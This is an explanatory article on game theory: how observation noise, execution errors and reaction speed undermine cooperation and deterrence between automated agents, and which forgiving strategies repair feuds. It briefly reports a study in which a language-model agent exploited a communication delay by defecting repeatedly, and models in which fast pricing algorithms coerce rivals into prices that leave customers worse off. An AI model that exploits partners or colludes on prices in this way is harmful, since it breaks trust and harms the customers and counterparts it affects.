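# How noise and speed degrade signaling between automated strategic agents

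## The basic game and what noise and speed mean in it

An automated strategic agent is a program that chooses its own actions in a setting where the result also depends on what other agents choose. Examples include pricing programs that react to a competitor's prices, trading systems, network-defence tools and AI agents that negotiate for different owners. When two agents with partly opposed interests meet repeatedly, as they often do, they can come to cooperate, or deter each other from attacking, without an outside authority to enforce any agreement. Both outcomes depend on signals, meaning anything an agent observes that carries information about another agent's action, type or intention. Noise is random error that makes the same signal possible after different actions. It leaves an agent unsure what the other one did, and fast interaction can leave it little time to find out. *Multi-Agent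 Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists conflict among the main ways groups of AI agents can fail, and information asymmetries, destabilising dynamics and problems of commitment and trust among the risk factors.

Suppose two companies each run a network-management agent, and the agents share a data link on the understanding that neither will overload the other's servers. One night each agent records a flood of requests from the other's addresses, and each loses a server for four minutes. The flood could be an attack by the other agent, the result of a faulty retry loop, or the work of a third party using forged addresses. Each agent must judge whether the other intended it. An agent intends a move if its decision rule selected that move, which need not involve anything like a human intention. An agent risks damaging a working relationship if it retaliates against an accident, and inviting another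 attack if it excuses a deliberate one.

A 2005 tournament for game-playing programs posed a simplified version of this problem in a category with random errors. *Accident or intention* describes an entry that models how the other program has behaved so far. When a move contradicts the model, the entry can wait a few moves to see whether the contradiction persists, which would suggest a change of policy rather than an accident. The best version came third of 165 contestants in its category, behind two programs that each had a large team of helper programs giving them points. Waiting was practical there because losing a few moves did little harm. The method is less useful to an agent that must answer within seconds, or whose server may not survive a second flood.

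### One round of the game

The standard model of such situations is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same time, and each either cooperates (keeps to the understanding) or defects (breaks it for its own gain). The first published description of the game, Friedman and Oprea note in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), was Merrill Flood's 1952 account of an informal session that ran for 100 rounds, so repetition was part of the subject from the start. Let the payoffs in each round be these, with A's payoff written first:

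| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 1 subtracted from each. The subtraction changes no decision, and it simplifies the arithmetic because continued mutual defection is then worth 0.

If the agents meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 4 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Both therefore defect and get 0, although they would each have got 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

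### Repetition, patience and retaliation

Repeating the game a known number of times gives the agents no reason to cooperate. In the last round, there is no later play to influence, so both defect. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. John Nash seems to have been the first to point this out, in correspondence that Flood quoted.

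The argument works only if the agents know which round is the last. When they don't, an agent that defects now can always reduce its later payoffs, an effect Axelrod (2000) calls the shadow of the future. The strength of this effect depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. δ depends on how much the agent minds waiting and how likely it is that there will be a next round. Experimenters usually control that likelihood. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, pairs of people continued to another round with probability 7/8, which corresponds to a δ of 0.875. If an agent also discounts each later round by 1 percent for the delay, its δ is 0.99 × 0.875, or about 0.87.

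An agent that expects a payoff of 2 in every round, forever, values the stream at 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ = 0.9.

Now suppose both agents use a trigger strategy, which means that they cooperate until a specified signal appears and then punish. In its harshest form, known as grim trigger, a single observed defection brings defection for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating against this strategy gets 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 4 at once and 0 in every round afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

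2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 20 and defecting yields 4, so the agent cooperates. At δ = 0.4, cooperating yields only 3.33, so the agent defects. Permanent retaliation therefore sustains cooperation in this game whenever the next round counts for at least half as much as the present one, provided that the agents see every move correctly.

The result shows only that cooperation is possible. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of δ, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Folk theorems show that patient players can sustain many outcomes between these two. As Fudenberg and colleagues stress, the theorems do not predict that players will cooperate.

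Under tit-for-tat, a gentler rule, an agent cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last observed move. Because the punishment is milder, agents must be more patient for it to deter defection. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gets 4 and then −1, instead of the 2 and 2 from steady cooperation. It gains 2 now and loses 3 a round later, so defecting is unprofitable only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

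Grim trigger's punishment is also more credible than tit-for-tat's. After a defection under grim trigger, both agents expect the other to defect forever, and defecting is then the best each can do, so neither has a reason to abandon the punishment. Under tit-for-tat, the victim may have a reason not to retaliate. If δ is 0.9 and the other agent has just defected but will go on copying, letting the defection pass restores 2 per round, worth 20. Retaliating brings 4, then −1 when the other copies the retaliation, then 4 again, and this alternating stream is worth about 16.3. A victim that compares the two would rather not retaliate. A strategy is subgame-perfect if following it remains worthwhile after every possible history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce, and Fudenberg and colleagues note that tit-for-tat typically fails this test. The failure matters little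 if nobody ever defects, but noise produces defections. *Include noise*, a manual page for the Axelrod tournament software, illustrates how a single flipped move can throw two tit-for-tat players into a loop of retaliation.

### Deterrence as the same calculation

Axelrod recalls in a *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992) that the danger of nuclear war led him to the repeated game. The game also models deterrence if "defect" is read as "attack" and "cooperate" as "hold back". Attacking an opponent who holds back gains 2 in the current round. Under grim trigger, the attacker then loses 2 in every later round, a loss with present value 2δ/(1 − δ). This loss is at least as large as the gain when δ ≥ 1/2, the threshold found above. In general, a threat deters if the punishment the attacker expects exceeds the gain from attacking.

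Many threats involve a single act of retaliation. Suppose an agent gains 2 by attacking and loses 5 if the target retaliates. If retaliation follows an attack with probability p, the threat deters the attack when 5p > 2, so p must exceed 40 percent. This assumes that an agent that doesn't attack is safe. If it would still suffer mistaken retaliation 10 percent of the time, only the added risk from attacking can deter it. The condition becomes 5(p − 0.1) > 2, so p must exceed 50 percent. If retaliation is equally likely whether or not the agent attacks, it has no deterrent effect, however severe it is.

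### Two kinds of error

An execution error occurs when an agent does something other than what it intended and both sides see what it did. For example, a pricing agent selects $10, a fault in the publishing software posts $8, and the rival reads $8 on the public page. In the main condition of an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, the computer introduced this kind of error by changing each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Both players saw the move that took effect, but only the player whose move had changed learned that it was a mistake.

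In an observation error, an agent does what it intended, but its partner sees something else. For example, an agent keeps to an agreed limit of 1,000 requests an hour, but a fault in the partner's logging counts some of them twice and records 1,400. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) used errors of this type in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, where each player received a report of the other's choice that was right 90 percent of the time.

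To the observer, both errors look like an unexpected defection that may or may not be deliberate. After an execution error, the accused agent can recognise its own mistake and could in principle accept a punishment or make amends. After an observation error, it has no mistake to recognise, so any retaliation seems unprovoked. An execution error such as a wrongly posted price also takes customers from the rival, which an observation error such as a miscounted log does not.

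An agent that learns its true payoffs can sometimes use them to detect an observation error. Aoyagi and colleagues prevented this by making each player's payoff depend only on that player's own choice and the report received. A player who cooperated got 46 points with a good report and 8 with a bad one, whatever the other player had actually done. Real agents are often in the same position. For example, a seller's own sales figures may be both its payoff and its only evidence about a rival.

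### Who sees the signal

Under public monitoring, all agents see the same signal, which may be wrong. For example, if two trading agents infer each other's behaviour from one exchange's price feed, the feed may mislead them, but it misleads both in the same way, and each knows what the other has read. Under private monitoring, each agent sees its own signal. The leading example in Matsushima and Kandori's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998) is secret price cutting. Each firm sees only its own sales, which fall when a rival secretly undercuts it but also fall by chance, so a firm with low sales may suspect cheating while its rival suspects nothing. Two pricing agents that can offer hidden discounts to individual customers face the same problem.

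Whether monitoring is public or private affects how players can respond to errors. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, each report is correct 90 percent of the time. Suppose both players cooperate and the errors in their two reports are independent. Both reports are correct with probability 0.81, exactly one is wrong with probability 0.18, and both are wrong with probability 0.01. With public monitoring, both players see both reports, so they can start and end a punishment together if a false defection appears. With private monitoring, a player who receives a false report of defection should infer a 90 percent chance that the other player received a correct report and expects cooperation to continue.

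This removes the common reference point that a trigger strategy relies on. If A is certain that B cooperated, a bad report can only be noise, and A should ignore it because B would see retaliation as an unprovoked attack. But if A ignores bad reports, B can defect without being punished. In the setting that Aoyagi and colleagues study, any equilibrium with some cooperation therefore requires the players to randomise, in proportions that keep bad reports worth acting on. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of the whole field to this lack of common information, but adds that theorists have found cooperative equilibria for some classes of game.

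### Four meanings of speed

Cooperation in a repeated game needs patient players, so that future payoffs matter to them, and it needs actions that leave a trace, so that the future can depend on what they do now. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show how the two combine. In any equilibrium, and whether monitoring is public or private, an agent's average gain from a given deviation cannot exceed

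√( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the agent's payoff ).

If the temptation to defect is larger than this, cooperation breaks down. Detectability measures how far a deviation shifts the signal probabilities. For a two-valued report that is wrong with probability ε, detectability is (1 − 2ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)), which is about 7.1 when ε is 10 percent and 0.17 when ε is 40 percent. Patience can make up for noise, but even a large increase in patience may not be enough. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the patience term by 11, while raising the error rate from 10 to 40 percent divides detectability by about 43.

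Noise affects this expression through detectability. Speed affects different parts of it depending on what has become faster, and people use "fast" to describe at least four different changes in agents.

One meaning of speed is more patience per round, with each round's signals as informative as before. If two agents play the same rounds in a tenth of the time, each waits less for its next payoff, so the discount factor δ rises. A lower interest rate or a better chance that the relationship will continue also raises δ.

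Another is a shorter decision period, the time an agent must wait before it can change its action. A seller that used to set prices once a day may now reset them every minute. This too brings δ closer to 1. At 5 percent annual interest, δ is about 0.95 for a one-year round and 0.9999 for a one-day round. But a minute of sales contains far less evidence about a rival's prices than a day of sales, so a shorter period also makes each round's signal less informative.

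A shorter reporting delay means that information about an action arrives sooner. Two agents might reset prices daily but receive sales data in weekly batches. If the data start to arrive every evening, the agents still act as often as before, but they learn of a suspicious day sooner and have to judge it without the rest of the week's data.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separated these three changes, using the interest rate to represent patience. They showed that all three are equivalent with perfect monitoring, which may be why people so readily treat them as one. With imperfect monitoring they have different effects, and a shorter decision period can even make cooperation harder.

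The reaction window is the time an agent has to respond before responding becomes useless or impossible. It often depends on the other side's capabilities. A defending agent has six hours to check whether an alarm is real if the intruder needs six hours to copy the database, but only forty seconds if the intruder can copy it in that time. A short reaction window can go with a long decision period, as when a committee that meets weekly has ten minutes to answer a warning. Conversely, a pricing agent that can act every second may have a month to decide how to respond to a rival's discount, and can spend most of it collecting evidence.

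## Fast reactions when every move is seen clearly

Suppose each agent sees every move of the other correctly. The test for whether grim trigger can sustain cooperation can then be written so that speed appears in it directly. Let r be the interest rate per unit of time and t the length of a decision period, so that δ = e^(−rt). Let π be what an agent earns per period when both cooperate, and g the extra it earns by defecting against a cooperator. Mutual defection earns 0. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when π/(1 − δ) ≥ π + g, that is, when δ ≥ g/(π + g). Taking logarithms gives

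r × t ≤ ln(1 + π/g),

which is the condition that Pearce and colleagues use as their benchmark for perfect monitoring. In the game of the previous section π and g are both 2, so the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is the old threshold of δ ≥ 1/2 expressed in time. A shorter period shrinks π and g in the same proportion, so the right-hand side stays where it is.

At 5 percent annual interest, two agents could leave their actions fixed for almost 14 years at a time and still cooperate. Interest alone is therefore seldom the obstacle. But r also includes the rate at which the relationship might end, and for software that rate can be high. If two trading agents expect to deal with each other for 100 minutes before someone withdraws one of them, r is about 0.01 per minute and the longest workable period is 69 minutes. If they expect only ten minutes, the longest workable period is about seven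 minutes.

Only the product of r and t matters, so halving r has the same effect as halving t. Reporting delay also multiplies t. If reports arrive only once every k periods, an agent can defect in all k periods before anyone finds out, and the condition becomes r × k × t ≤ ln(1 + π/g). All three variables affect how long a defector gains before punishment starts, relative to how long the relationship matters. Shortening that time always helps cooperation when agents see moves clearly, but can hurt it when signals are noisy.

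### Cooperation in continuous time

Friedman and Oprea tested the effect of reaction time on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They paired the students at random for 60 seconds at a time and let them switch between cooperation and defection whenever they liked. In one treatment, each player's screen showed the other's current choice with a lag of less than 50 milliseconds, and points accumulated continuously. Another treatment divided the 60 seconds into eight subperiods and revealed the other player's choice only at the end of each. In a one-shot treatment, players learned nothing until the 60 seconds were over. The length of play and the points at stake were the same in all treatments.

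Each player earned 10 points when both cooperated, and a player who cooperated against a defector earned 0. The other two payoffs varied. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after playing 12 games.

| Defecting alone pays | Mutual defection pays | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
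| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All versions | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

The high cooperation rates in continuous time are surprising because everyone knew when the game would end, so by the backward reasoning set out earlier, nobody should have cooperated. Friedman and Oprea attribute them to how little a player loses by not defecting first. Suppose a player cooperates to the end unless the other defects, and answers a defection after a lag of τ, measured as a fraction of the 60 seconds. This player loses at most (x + y − 10)τ points compared with the best possible reply, where x is the payoff for defecting alone and y the payoff for mutual defection. The median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds, or about 1 percent of the game, so with x = 18 and y = 4 the maximum loss was about 0.12 points out of 10. With eight subperiods, the lag is an eighth of the game and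 the maximum loss is 1.5 points. A player loses far more by defecting too early: nearly 2 points for defecting 20 seconds sooner than necessary. Players who don't mind losing a tenth of a point therefore have little reason to defect first, and the backward reasoning never starts.

From this argument the two economists derived a formula for the median cooperation rate, 1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y). They had chosen the class of near-equilibria it uses partly because that class suited their first results, and other near-equilibria exist, so a good fit to those results proves little. New sessions with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 subperiods provided a better test. As the formula predicted, the median pair did not cooperate with 2 or 4 subperiods, and cooperation then rose almost in a straight line as the lag shrank, approaching the continuous rate at 60.

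Fast reactions also let players try to restore cooperation with little loss if the attempt failed. A player stuck in mutual defection could cooperate for a second, then go back to defecting if the other player didn't respond. Of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation, 95 percent reached it, typically within three seconds. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to cooperation in 85 percent of cases.

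Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, repeated the 60-second game with different payoffs and a different population, students in Bologna who could change their action every 0.16 seconds. Their median in later games was 91 percent. They then compared games of fixed length with games that could end at any instant, and found a limit to what speed can do:

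| Average length | Fixed ending: median cooperation | Random ending: median cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 79% | 47% |

These medians cover all games, including early ones in which players were still learning. In Dal Bó's 2005 experiment with separate rounds, by contrast, random endings produced more cooperation than fixed ones. The inequality doesn't explain the 47 percent either. Its limit with these payoffs is again ln 2, or about 0.69, and a game expected to last 20 seconds has an r of 0.05 per second. Players who began by cooperating with a defector took about 1.6 seconds to start defecting too, so r × t was about 0.08, far below the limit.

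Bigoni and colleagues attribute the difference to learning. A random ending cuts some games off after a few seconds, and in those games the defector comes out ahead because the punishment has barely begun. Averaged over short random games, always defecting against a conditional cooperator earned 0.48 points per second, compared with 0.14 in short games of fixed length. Two cooperators earned 1 point per second each in both cases, so cooperating with a cooperative partner still earned more, but players needed more games to learn this. A simple model in which people repeat whatever has earned well so far fitted their behaviour closely. Agents that learn by trial and error could be slow to cooperate for the same reason, even if they see every move perfectly and react instantly.

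### Waiting for late observations

Agents often learn of each other's moves several rounds late, especially when rounds are short. A fixed delay that both agents know about only lengthens the effective period. Variable delays are harder to handle. If A defects in round 5 and doesn't know when B will see it, A cannot tell in round 8 whether B is about to cooperate or punish.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) handles late observations by having the agents wait before responding. Suppose every observation arrives within two rounds. The agents split the game into three interleaved threads: rounds 0, 3, 6 and so on; rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on; and rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on. In each round they respond only to what happened earlier in that thread. By round 3 both have certainly seen round 0, so each thread is an ordinary repeated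 game without delay. This requires more patient agents, because the next round of a thread is three rounds away and its discount factor is δ³ instead of δ.

In general, if observations arrive within K rounds, the agents need K + 1 threads, and the δ they need is the (K + 1)th root of the δ they would need without delay. In the standard game, a delay of up to nine rounds raises the requirement from 0.5 to 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.93. The inequality gives the same requirement for a period ten times as long. An agent must also know which round each observation belongs to, which it could read from a timestamp in a log.

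If delays have no upper limit, or some observations never arrive, the agents can't become certain by waiting. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers show that very patient agents can still cooperate when there are two players and the observations that arrive are almost always accurate, or when the players can also exchange messages.

### Language-model agents with a delay

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, University of Tokyo, 2026) studies the continuous game with agents run by large language models. Two copies of GPT-5-mini, or two of Claude Sonnet 4, played for 60 simulated seconds with the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every second, each agent received the last 15 seconds of history, described what the other agent seemed to be like, predicted the results of cooperating and defecting, and chose between them. Its choice took effect,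 and became visible to the other agent, only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The prompt stated the delay and told the agent to maximise its own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

For both models, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, where one agent defects while the other cooperates, rose and then fell. Mutual defection hardly changed.

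The initial fall is what the theory predicts, since a defector benefits for longer when retaliation comes late. One agent's written reasoning shows that it also mistook late retaliation for tolerance, even though it knew about the delay. After defecting without being punished, it concluded that its opponent was patient and wanted to keep cooperating, and it defected again. To explain the recovery, Nishimoto and colleagues point out that their agents mostly copied each other's moves, so one defection set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation. At long delays, each link takes so long that few fit into the game. A simple simulation reproduced the U-shape using agents that usually play tit-for-tat and otherwise defect with a probability that grows with the delay.

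The fall at moderate delays is easier to trust than the recovery. The researchers ran only ten games for each delay and always assigned both agents the same very agreeable, careless and anxious personality. By their account, agreeableness made the agents return quickly to cooperation after defecting, and less agreeable agents might have shown no recovery. The researchers also calculated their rates from the last 20 seconds of each game, when an agent with a 20-second delay can no longer make a choice that takes effect before the end. A longer game would allow more retaliation, and the recovery might disappear.

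### When one agent is faster

Both agents in the Tokyo games had equal delays. If the delays differ, the inequality has to hold for each agent separately, with the other agent's reaction time as t. Suppose A reacts within a second and B needs an hour, in a relationship expected to last 50 minutes. A deters B, because B gains almost nothing by defecting. B cannot deter A, because A can profit from a defection for a full hour, which puts r × t at 1.2, well over the limit of 0.69. Making A faster would not change this, because cooperation on equal terms depends on the slower agent's reaction time.

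The two might still cooperate on unequal terms. If they could divide their joint payoff of 4 as they liked, A would keep cooperating for a share of at least 2.8, and the remaining 1.2 is more than B could get by defecting. Very patient agents don't need such a concession. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) proves that the folk theorem still holds with fixed delays that differ from player to player.

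*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models sellers that react at unequal speeds, where "cooperation" between them means higher prices for their customers. One firm sets its price at the start of each period and cares only about profit in that period. Its rival has committed to an algorithm that sees this price and responds before the period ends. Suppose the slow firm sets its price once a day and the algorithm needs six hours to react. A low price wins customers for six hours, but then the rival undercuts it for the other eighteen, so the slow firm does better by pricing high. Ordinary collusion would fail with such a short-sighted firm because it relies on fear of future punishment, but here the punishment arrives within the only period the firm cares about.

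The fast firm can end up with more than its share of what the two would earn by colluding, and customers can end up worse off than under collusion. Both results require commitment as well as speed. A firm that commits itself without being faster also raises prices, but most of the gain goes to its rival. Brown and MacKay also simulate a slow firm that sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts by trial and error. This firm still raises its price, because every price cut seems to win few customers. Their earlier study, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that all firms can obtain higher prices when one adopts superior pricing technology. They also cite field evidence from Byrne and colleagues (2025), who studied a petrol retailer that lost its quick view of rivals' prices in a legal settlement and found that unequal pricing frequency raises prices.

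In these models the fast agent reasons as well as the slow one, but among current language models, faster ones often have worse judgement. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a decision model that took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six video games when the games paused for each answer. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

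Those were single-player games. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put four agents into one arena and found a less complete reversal. In a fight for survival, Gemini-3.1 Pro, which needed about 3 seconds per response, scored 0.82 out of 1 when the game waited for it and 0.54 when the game advanced every 40 milliseconds. The small model Qwen-3.5 9B responded in a tenth of a second but scored only 0.12. Delay hurt teamwork much more. When four copies of Gemini collected coins together, their score fell from 0.78 to 0.04, while a simple rule-based program scored about 0.34 at either speed. These agents could not send messages, and because they shared a goal they had no temptation to defect, so their failure was one of coordination.

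A longer reaction window can reduce a slow agent's losses. In *Four Bridges*, a game in Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), four agents have 35 seconds to discuss which of four rooms to enter and another 35 to commit to a choice. The game continues while a model is responding, so a slow model gets fewer turns and delivers fewer messages. An agent whose vote never registers loses a point, but an undisclosed grace period of 45 seconds lets late votes count.

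## How mistakes start feuds, and which forgiving strategies end them

An agent that immediately retaliates against every defection also retaliates against accidental ones. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 3 a fault turns A's intended cooperation (C) into defection (D). Both agents see the defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
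| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 4, B copies A's defection from round 3, while A copies B's cooperation. They swap moves in round 5 and keep taking turns defecting, each averaging 1.5 per round instead of 2. An observation error has the same effect. If A had cooperated in round 3 but B had recorded a defection, B would still have defected in round 4 and A in round 5.

Only another error can break the pattern, and it may make matters worse. In round 8, A is due to cooperate and B to defect. If B cooperates by mistake, both cooperate from then on. If A defects by mistake, both defect, and because each copies the other, they keep defecting until the next mistake.

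Now let errors continue, with each move coming out as its opposite with probability ε. Call the long-run share of rounds in which an agent cooperates x. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the next round if its partner cooperated and no error occurs, or if its partner defected and an error does occur. So

x = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x), which gives x = 1/2.

The error rate doesn't affect the long-run level of cooperation, which falls to 50 percent whether agents make one error in a hundred moves or one in a million. The two agents' moves within a round also become independent, because each move is the latest copy in a separate chain. All four outcomes are then equally common, so the average payoff is (2 − 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1.25, the same as if both agents chose their moves by tossing coins.

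A lower error rate slows the decline in cooperation. At error rate ε, the probability of cooperation in round n is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ/2. It drops to 75 percent after 34 rounds with 1 percent errors, and after about 350 rounds with 0.1 percent errors. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found this drastic deterioration at arbitrarily low noise levels and proposed adding some unconditional generosity to the rule.

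### Permanent retaliation

Under the grim trigger strategy of the basic theory, which retaliates permanently, cooperation ends at the first error by either agent. If each agent errs with probability 1 percent per round, the chance of at least one error in a round is 1.99 percent, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. Cooperation would then last about seven weeks between agents that move once a day, but only a twentieth of a second between agents that move 1,000 times a second. At one error in a million moves, it would last nearly 1,400 years on average for the daily agents and a little over eight minutes for the fast ones.

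For a short relationship this may be good enough, since ten rounds pass without an error 82 percent of the time. The comparison also assumes that every move carries the same risk. The number of faults in the publishing software may depend on the number of price changes, but the number of network failures depends on elapsed time, so faster moves don't make them happen sooner. When errors depend on elapsed time, speed can even help, though only for agents that restore cooperation after an error, because a two-round repair takes two milliseconds instead of two days.

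Permanent retaliation did badly even without noise. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, recalls that it came 7th of 14 entries in his first computer tournament and 52nd of 62 in his second, where it was the worst of the 39 rules that never defected first. Other programs occasionally defected to test whether they could exploit their opponent, and the rule then defected for the rest of the match, which left both sides with poor scores. A random error triggers the same retaliation. Axelrod also notes that the rule could not announce its threat, so the other program could detect it only after setting it off.

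### Four ways to end a feud

The next table shows what happens after the same mistake when both agents follow a more tolerant rule. "DC" means that A defects and B cooperates. The last two columns give long-run cooperation when each move has a 1 or 10 percent chance of an execution error. Because an error turns cooperation into defection, even two agents that always try to cooperate reach only 99 and 90 percent.

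| Rule | Mistake | What follows | 1% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD, DC, CD, … | 50% | 50% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | DC | CD, DC, … until one lets it pass | 97% | 79% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC | CD, then CC | 98% | 83% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD, then CC | 97% | 76% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | DC | CC | 99% | 89% |

The most tolerant rule does best on these figures, which assume that both agents follow the rule. The rules differ a good deal in what happens when only one agent follows them, or when the agents misperceive moves.

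### Generous tit-for-tat: forgiving at random

A generous tit-for-tat player always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers a defection with cooperation with some probability q. The question is how large q can be before a partner finds it worth defecting. Write T for the payoff from defecting alone (4 here), R for mutual cooperation (2), P for mutual defection (0) and S for cooperating alone (−1). The usual choice, which the Axelrod software's *Overview of strategies* also gives, is

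q = min( 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) ).

Each term limits q to prevent one kind of exploitation. An agent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R = 2, and loses R − S = 3 in the next round if its partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. The agent gains nothing overall if 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. An agent that always defects earns 4 when its partner forgives and 0 otherwise, an average of 4q, which exceeds the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 only if q is above 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so q = 1/3.

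Long-run cooperation follows from the same reasoning as before. An agent now intends to cooperate with probability x + (1 − x)/3, and after allowing for errors

x = (1 + ε)/(1 + 4ε),

which is 97 percent at ε = 0.01 and 79 percent at ε = 0.1. The average payoff is 1.97 in the first case and 1.74 in the second, against 1.25 for tit-for-tat. A single mistake leads to two retaliations on average before someone lets one pass.

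Forgiving at random repairs both execution and observation errors because the agent doesn't have to determine who was at fault. When the errors are in observation rather than execution, cooperation is slightly higher, at 98 and 86 percent, because misreading a move is not itself a defection.

At q = 1/3, retaliation is only just enough to deter exploitation. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages exactly 2, the same as a steady cooperator, while the generous agent's average drops to 1.17. This calculation ignores discounting. Because retaliation comes a round later, the true limit is q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and 0 at δ = 2/3. Two agents that are just patient enough for tit-for-tat therefore cannot forgive any defections without making exploitation profitable. At δ = 0.9, the stricter limit reduces cooperation only slightly, and agents with a 1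 percent error rate still cooperate about 96 percent of the time.

Generous tit-for-tat is not an exact equilibrium even then, because it shares tit-for-tat's weakness that a victim may do better not to retaliate.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a related family of rules that hold every opponent to the same long-run average payoff, whatever it does. With the payoffs used here, one such rule cooperates after mutual cooperation and after exploiting the partner, with probability 1/3 after being exploited, and with probability 2/3 after mutual defection. Every opponent then averages 2 per round. An opponent that always defects neither gains nor loses compared with one that cooperates, but the agent following the rule averages −0.5 against it. A rule can therefore be safe, in the sense that exploiting it is pointless, and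 still score very badly against a partner that exploits it anyway.

### Contrite tit-for-tat: accepting a deserved punishment

A contrite agent distinguishes retaliation from aggression by tracking whether each agent is in good or bad standing. An agent is in good standing after it cooperates and in bad standing after it defects, unless it was provoked, meaning that it was in good standing and the other agent was not. The contrite agent cooperates unless provoked.

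After A defects by mistake, A is in bad standing and B is in good standing. In the next round, B defects, which it may do without losing its good standing, and A cooperates, which restores A's. With both in good standing, they return to cooperation. The mistake lowers each agent's total score by 1 point, and long-run cooperation is 1/(1 + 2ε).

The rule is also hard to exploit. An agent that always defects gains 4 in the first round and 0 afterwards. One that defects, accepts punishment and defects again averages 1.5 per round. With these payoffs contrition needs δ ≥ 2/3, as tit-for-tat does, but unlike tit-for-tat it gives an agent good reason to carry out each step. The victim gains 4 by punishing and keeps its good standing. The offender gets −1 for submitting when it could get 0 by resisting, but resisting only postpones the return to 2 per round. Boerlijst and colleagues, crediting the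 proof to Robert Sugden, show that the rule is evolutionarily stable when execution errors are rare, meaning that no other rule earns more in a population of contrite agents.

They also simulated 100 populations that started with only defectors, made execution errors 0.1 percent of the time, and occasionally acquired random new rules. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was high, 79 populations settled on contrite tit-for-tat or a close variant, and when it was low, 71 did. Contrite tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors as easily as plain tit-for-tat can, whereas generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do poorly among defectors and need another rule to establish cooperation first.

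Contrition depends on the two agents agreeing about what happened. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation as defection. A now records B as being in bad standing, so it defects and counts the defection as justified. B records an unprovoked defection by A, so it defects in turn and also counts this as justified. By then A has gone back to cooperating, so it records another unprovoked defection by B. The two alternate as tit-for-tat players do, at an average of 1.5, each in good standing by its own record. Contrition can't end this feud because it relies on the guilty agent making amends, and neither agent is guilty after an observation error.

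Contrition also requires each agent to store both agents' standings. When two agents have been taking turns to defect, which one should submit depends on who defected first. Boerlijst and colleagues note that remembering a fixed number of past moves is not enough to determine this, because the first defection may lie further back. Axelrod discusses a simpler rule, Bernd Lahno's Moderate Envy, under which an agent defects only when the other has defected more often in total. It works much like contrition after an execution error, and it fails in the same way after an observation error, because the two agents' counts then disagree permanently.

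### Win-stay, lose-shift

An agent that plays win-stay, lose-shift, often called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 2 or 4 and switches if it earned 0 or −1. This means it cooperates whenever both agents made the same move in the previous round. When A defects by mistake, it earns 4 and defects again, while B earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation.

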